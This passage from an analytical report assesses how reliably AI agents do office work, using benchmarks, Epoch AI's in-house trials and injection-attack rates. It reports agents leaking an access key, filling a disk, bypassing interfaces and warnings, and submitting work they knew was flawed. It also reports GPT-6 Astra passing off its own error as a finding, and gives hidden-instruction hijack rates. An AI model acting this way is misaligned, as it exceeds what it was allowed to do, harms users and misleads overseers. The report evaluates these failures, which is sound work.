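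Agents also guess instead of asking the user. In another workflow, the agent handles an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors to the United States need. The application lacks some financial evidence, which the agent can request from the simulated user. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application instead. Six workflows test whether agents ask when they should, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% partial credit on them, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5. Six workflows are too few to rank the two models, but neither did well.

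Some agents forget information they gather during a task. In the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence as it went through the websites, but the daily allowances and attachments were no longer exactly right when it submitted the claim. Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses to the way agents store what they have learned, often only in a compressed version of their own reasoning. Better notes can help, as StateAct's summaries and checklist did.

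Many agents also stop without checking their work. In the same expense claim, an agent read the rules for account codes, compared the bank charges and submitted the form with wrong fields and missing details. In a design task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

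To find out which difficulties caused the failures, Yuan and colleagues labelled attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each of ten kinds of difficulty, they recorded whether the agent handled it, failed at it or never reached it. Scores were lowest where the agent had to work out something it hadn't been told, keep track of many items, reconcile sources that disagreed, or notice that the facts had changed. Each of the first three difficulties occurs in 36% to 40% of the workflows. They are just as common in real offices, where nobody writes down everything a colleague already knows.

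All of these attempts date from June 2026 or earlier. On a somewhat changed version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 completes about twice as many workflows as the best agent did then, so some of these failures must have become rarer. We can't tell which ones without a newer analysis.

### Damage that the score leaves out

An agent can complete a task and still do harm along the way. Yuan and colleagues added checks for side effects to some of the workflows. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, but published a secret access key along with it. Another detected that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

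Agents also forced their way past obstacles. One repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Across 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%.

StateAct deliberately bypasses the interface and gets better results at a lower cost. But websites often put safeguards in the interface, such as a confirmation page or a warning that an order is final, and an agent that sends its request directly to the server may never see them.

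Other people can cause damage too, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, such as an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent receives this text together with the content it needs for its task, and has to recognise that the text didn't come from the user. RedTeamCUA tests this weakness. According to the Qwen team's report on Qwen-CUA, such attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time against that model and 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

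Qwen-CUA scored higher than the other agent on OSWorld-Verified in the same report, yet it was over 20 times as easy to hijack. Skill with software therefore doesn't protect an agent from manipulation, and a company that chooses an agent by benchmark score alone could pick the more vulnerable one.

If each hostile message had even a 0.7% chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have about a 50% chance of falling for at least one. At 16.4%, it would take only four messages. The everyday risk is much smaller because most emails and web pages contain no attack. But real attackers choose their targets and can keep rewording a message until it works, so a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too low.

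### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Benchmarks leave out much of what an employee does, so Epoch AI tried giving its own work to AI models. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small first attempt. One researcher, Anson Ho, chose three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to complete it on their own, but the agents failed all three.

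The group ran a larger trial in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

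Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

As with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, an agent can do most of a job and still leave a person with work to do. A score of 65% doesn't mean the agent saves 65% of the time a person would spend on the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones.

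In one task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This error is especially serious because the report would have looked complete to anyone who didn't check how the experiment worked. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a crowded chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

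The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to judge what mattered. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

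The lack of passes is limited evidence. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed one task, a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. If Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, the remaining set will always look unsolved. The standard also comes from a single research organisation with demanding editors, and 11 tasks are a small sample of office work.

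The trial's five areas depend largely on writing, code, data and design, so it isn't mainly a test of operating software, even though the models had accounts and files to work with. None of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe came from a wrong click or an unfamiliar menu. The trial is therefore better evidence about the judgement a research job requires than about an agent's ability to fill in forms or update records. OSWorld 2.0 is more informative about tasks such as copying invoices into an accounting program.

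### Paid projects and everyday use

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work: 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and computer-aided design. It measures how often an agent delivers work that a paying client would accept. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months.

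That is a sixfold increase, and it is hard to dismiss as tuning to a marking script because people judged the results. Even so, a client would have turned down about five projects out of six. The projects are worth $600 each on average, so most probably take much longer than an OSWorld 2.0 workflow. The low score doesn't show that agents fail at smaller jobs for the same clients.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Astra for jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. The recommendation doesn't show how often the agent gets such jobs right or how many customers check its work. OpenAI and the Qwen team both build pauses for confirmation into their agents, which suggests some caution.

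Epoch now partly automates the basic chart that it removed from its trial, which is a small example but the most concrete one of actual use in this evidence. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow, each when its results become good enough to use without corrections. On this view, a company will benefit little while an agent improves from 40% to 90% of the required quality, and much more once it reaches the full standard. That may be too pessimistic, because a draft that needs ten minutes of corrections is still useful if writing it would have taken an hour.

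### Which tasks an agent can do alone

People use "unsupervised" for two arrangements. A user may leave the agent alone and review the result afterwards, which requires only that the agent can't do much damage while it works. Or the user may use the result without looking at it, in which case the agent has to be right nearly every time.

The reliability an agent needs for the second arrangement depends on the value of a correct result and the loss from a wrong one that nobody notices. Let p be the chance that a result is correct, V that value and L that loss. Using the results unchecked is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if L is less than V times the odds of success, p/(1 − p).

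Claude Fable 5 scores 86% on OSWorld-Verified, or about six successes for every failure. At that rate, a short edit that saves a dollar's worth of time is worth using unchecked if a mistake costs less than about six dollars. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0, or about 0.7 successes for every failure. An expense claim that saves $50 of somebody's time is then worth submitting unchecked only if a wrong claim costs less than about $36, and correcting one with the finance department could easily cost more.

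An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time if someone reviews its work. Suppose the reviewer finds every error and has to redo each failed workflow from the beginning. With a success rate of 41.7%, the agent saves an average of 40 minutes on a 96-minute workflow, minus the time for the review. If the review takes 15 minutes, delegating the work saves 25 minutes on average. The saving disappears if the errors are so hard to find that the review takes 40 minutes.

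This gives a large advantage to tasks that can be checked easily and reliably. GPT-5 succeeded on 62.6% of OSWorld tasks with a single attempt, and on 79% at least once in ten attempts. A program that compares an invoice total with the bank statement can reject the bad attempts without taking up anyone's time, as long as the agent works on copies until one passes.

The table applies all this to common kinds of work, as of December 2026.

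| Kind of task | Main evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short edits to copies of files in common programs | 86–90% on OSWorld-Verified | Leave the agent alone and glance at the result |
| Data entry with totals or records to match | Repeated attempts help when a check is reliable | Leave the agent alone and let a program check every result |
| Basic charts from clean data | Epoch AI partly automates one | Leave the agent alone and look at the chart |
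| Workflows of an hour or two across several programs | 41.7% completion at best | Leave the agent alone on copies, then review every detail |
| Workflows of three hours or more | No completions among the models with results by length | Split the work and review each part |
| Payments, deletions and messages to other people | Harmful side effects; no way to undo them | Require confirmation before the final step |
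| Reading outside email or websites with access to private data | Attacks succeed 0.7% to 16.4% of the time | Limit what the agent can reach and send |
| Research, editing and design that depend on judgement | No model met Epoch AI's standard | Treat the result as a draft |

Only the first three rows come close to unsupervised work, and even there someone or something still checks the result. The other rows could change quickly. If Claude Fable 5.1's successors reached 80% on OSWorld 2.0, the odds of success in the expense example would rise to four to one, so the same $50 saving would justify risking a loss of up to $200. The row on payments depends less on scores, because a single wrong transfer can cost more than hundreds of correct ones save.

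A company can get a better answer for its own tasks by recording an agent's results. If the agent completes a job correctly 30 times in a row, its failure rate on that job is probably below 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 correct results in a row. One or two successes prove little, since the same agent often completes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. The company also has to restart the record, at least in part, when the developer replaces the model or the software changes.
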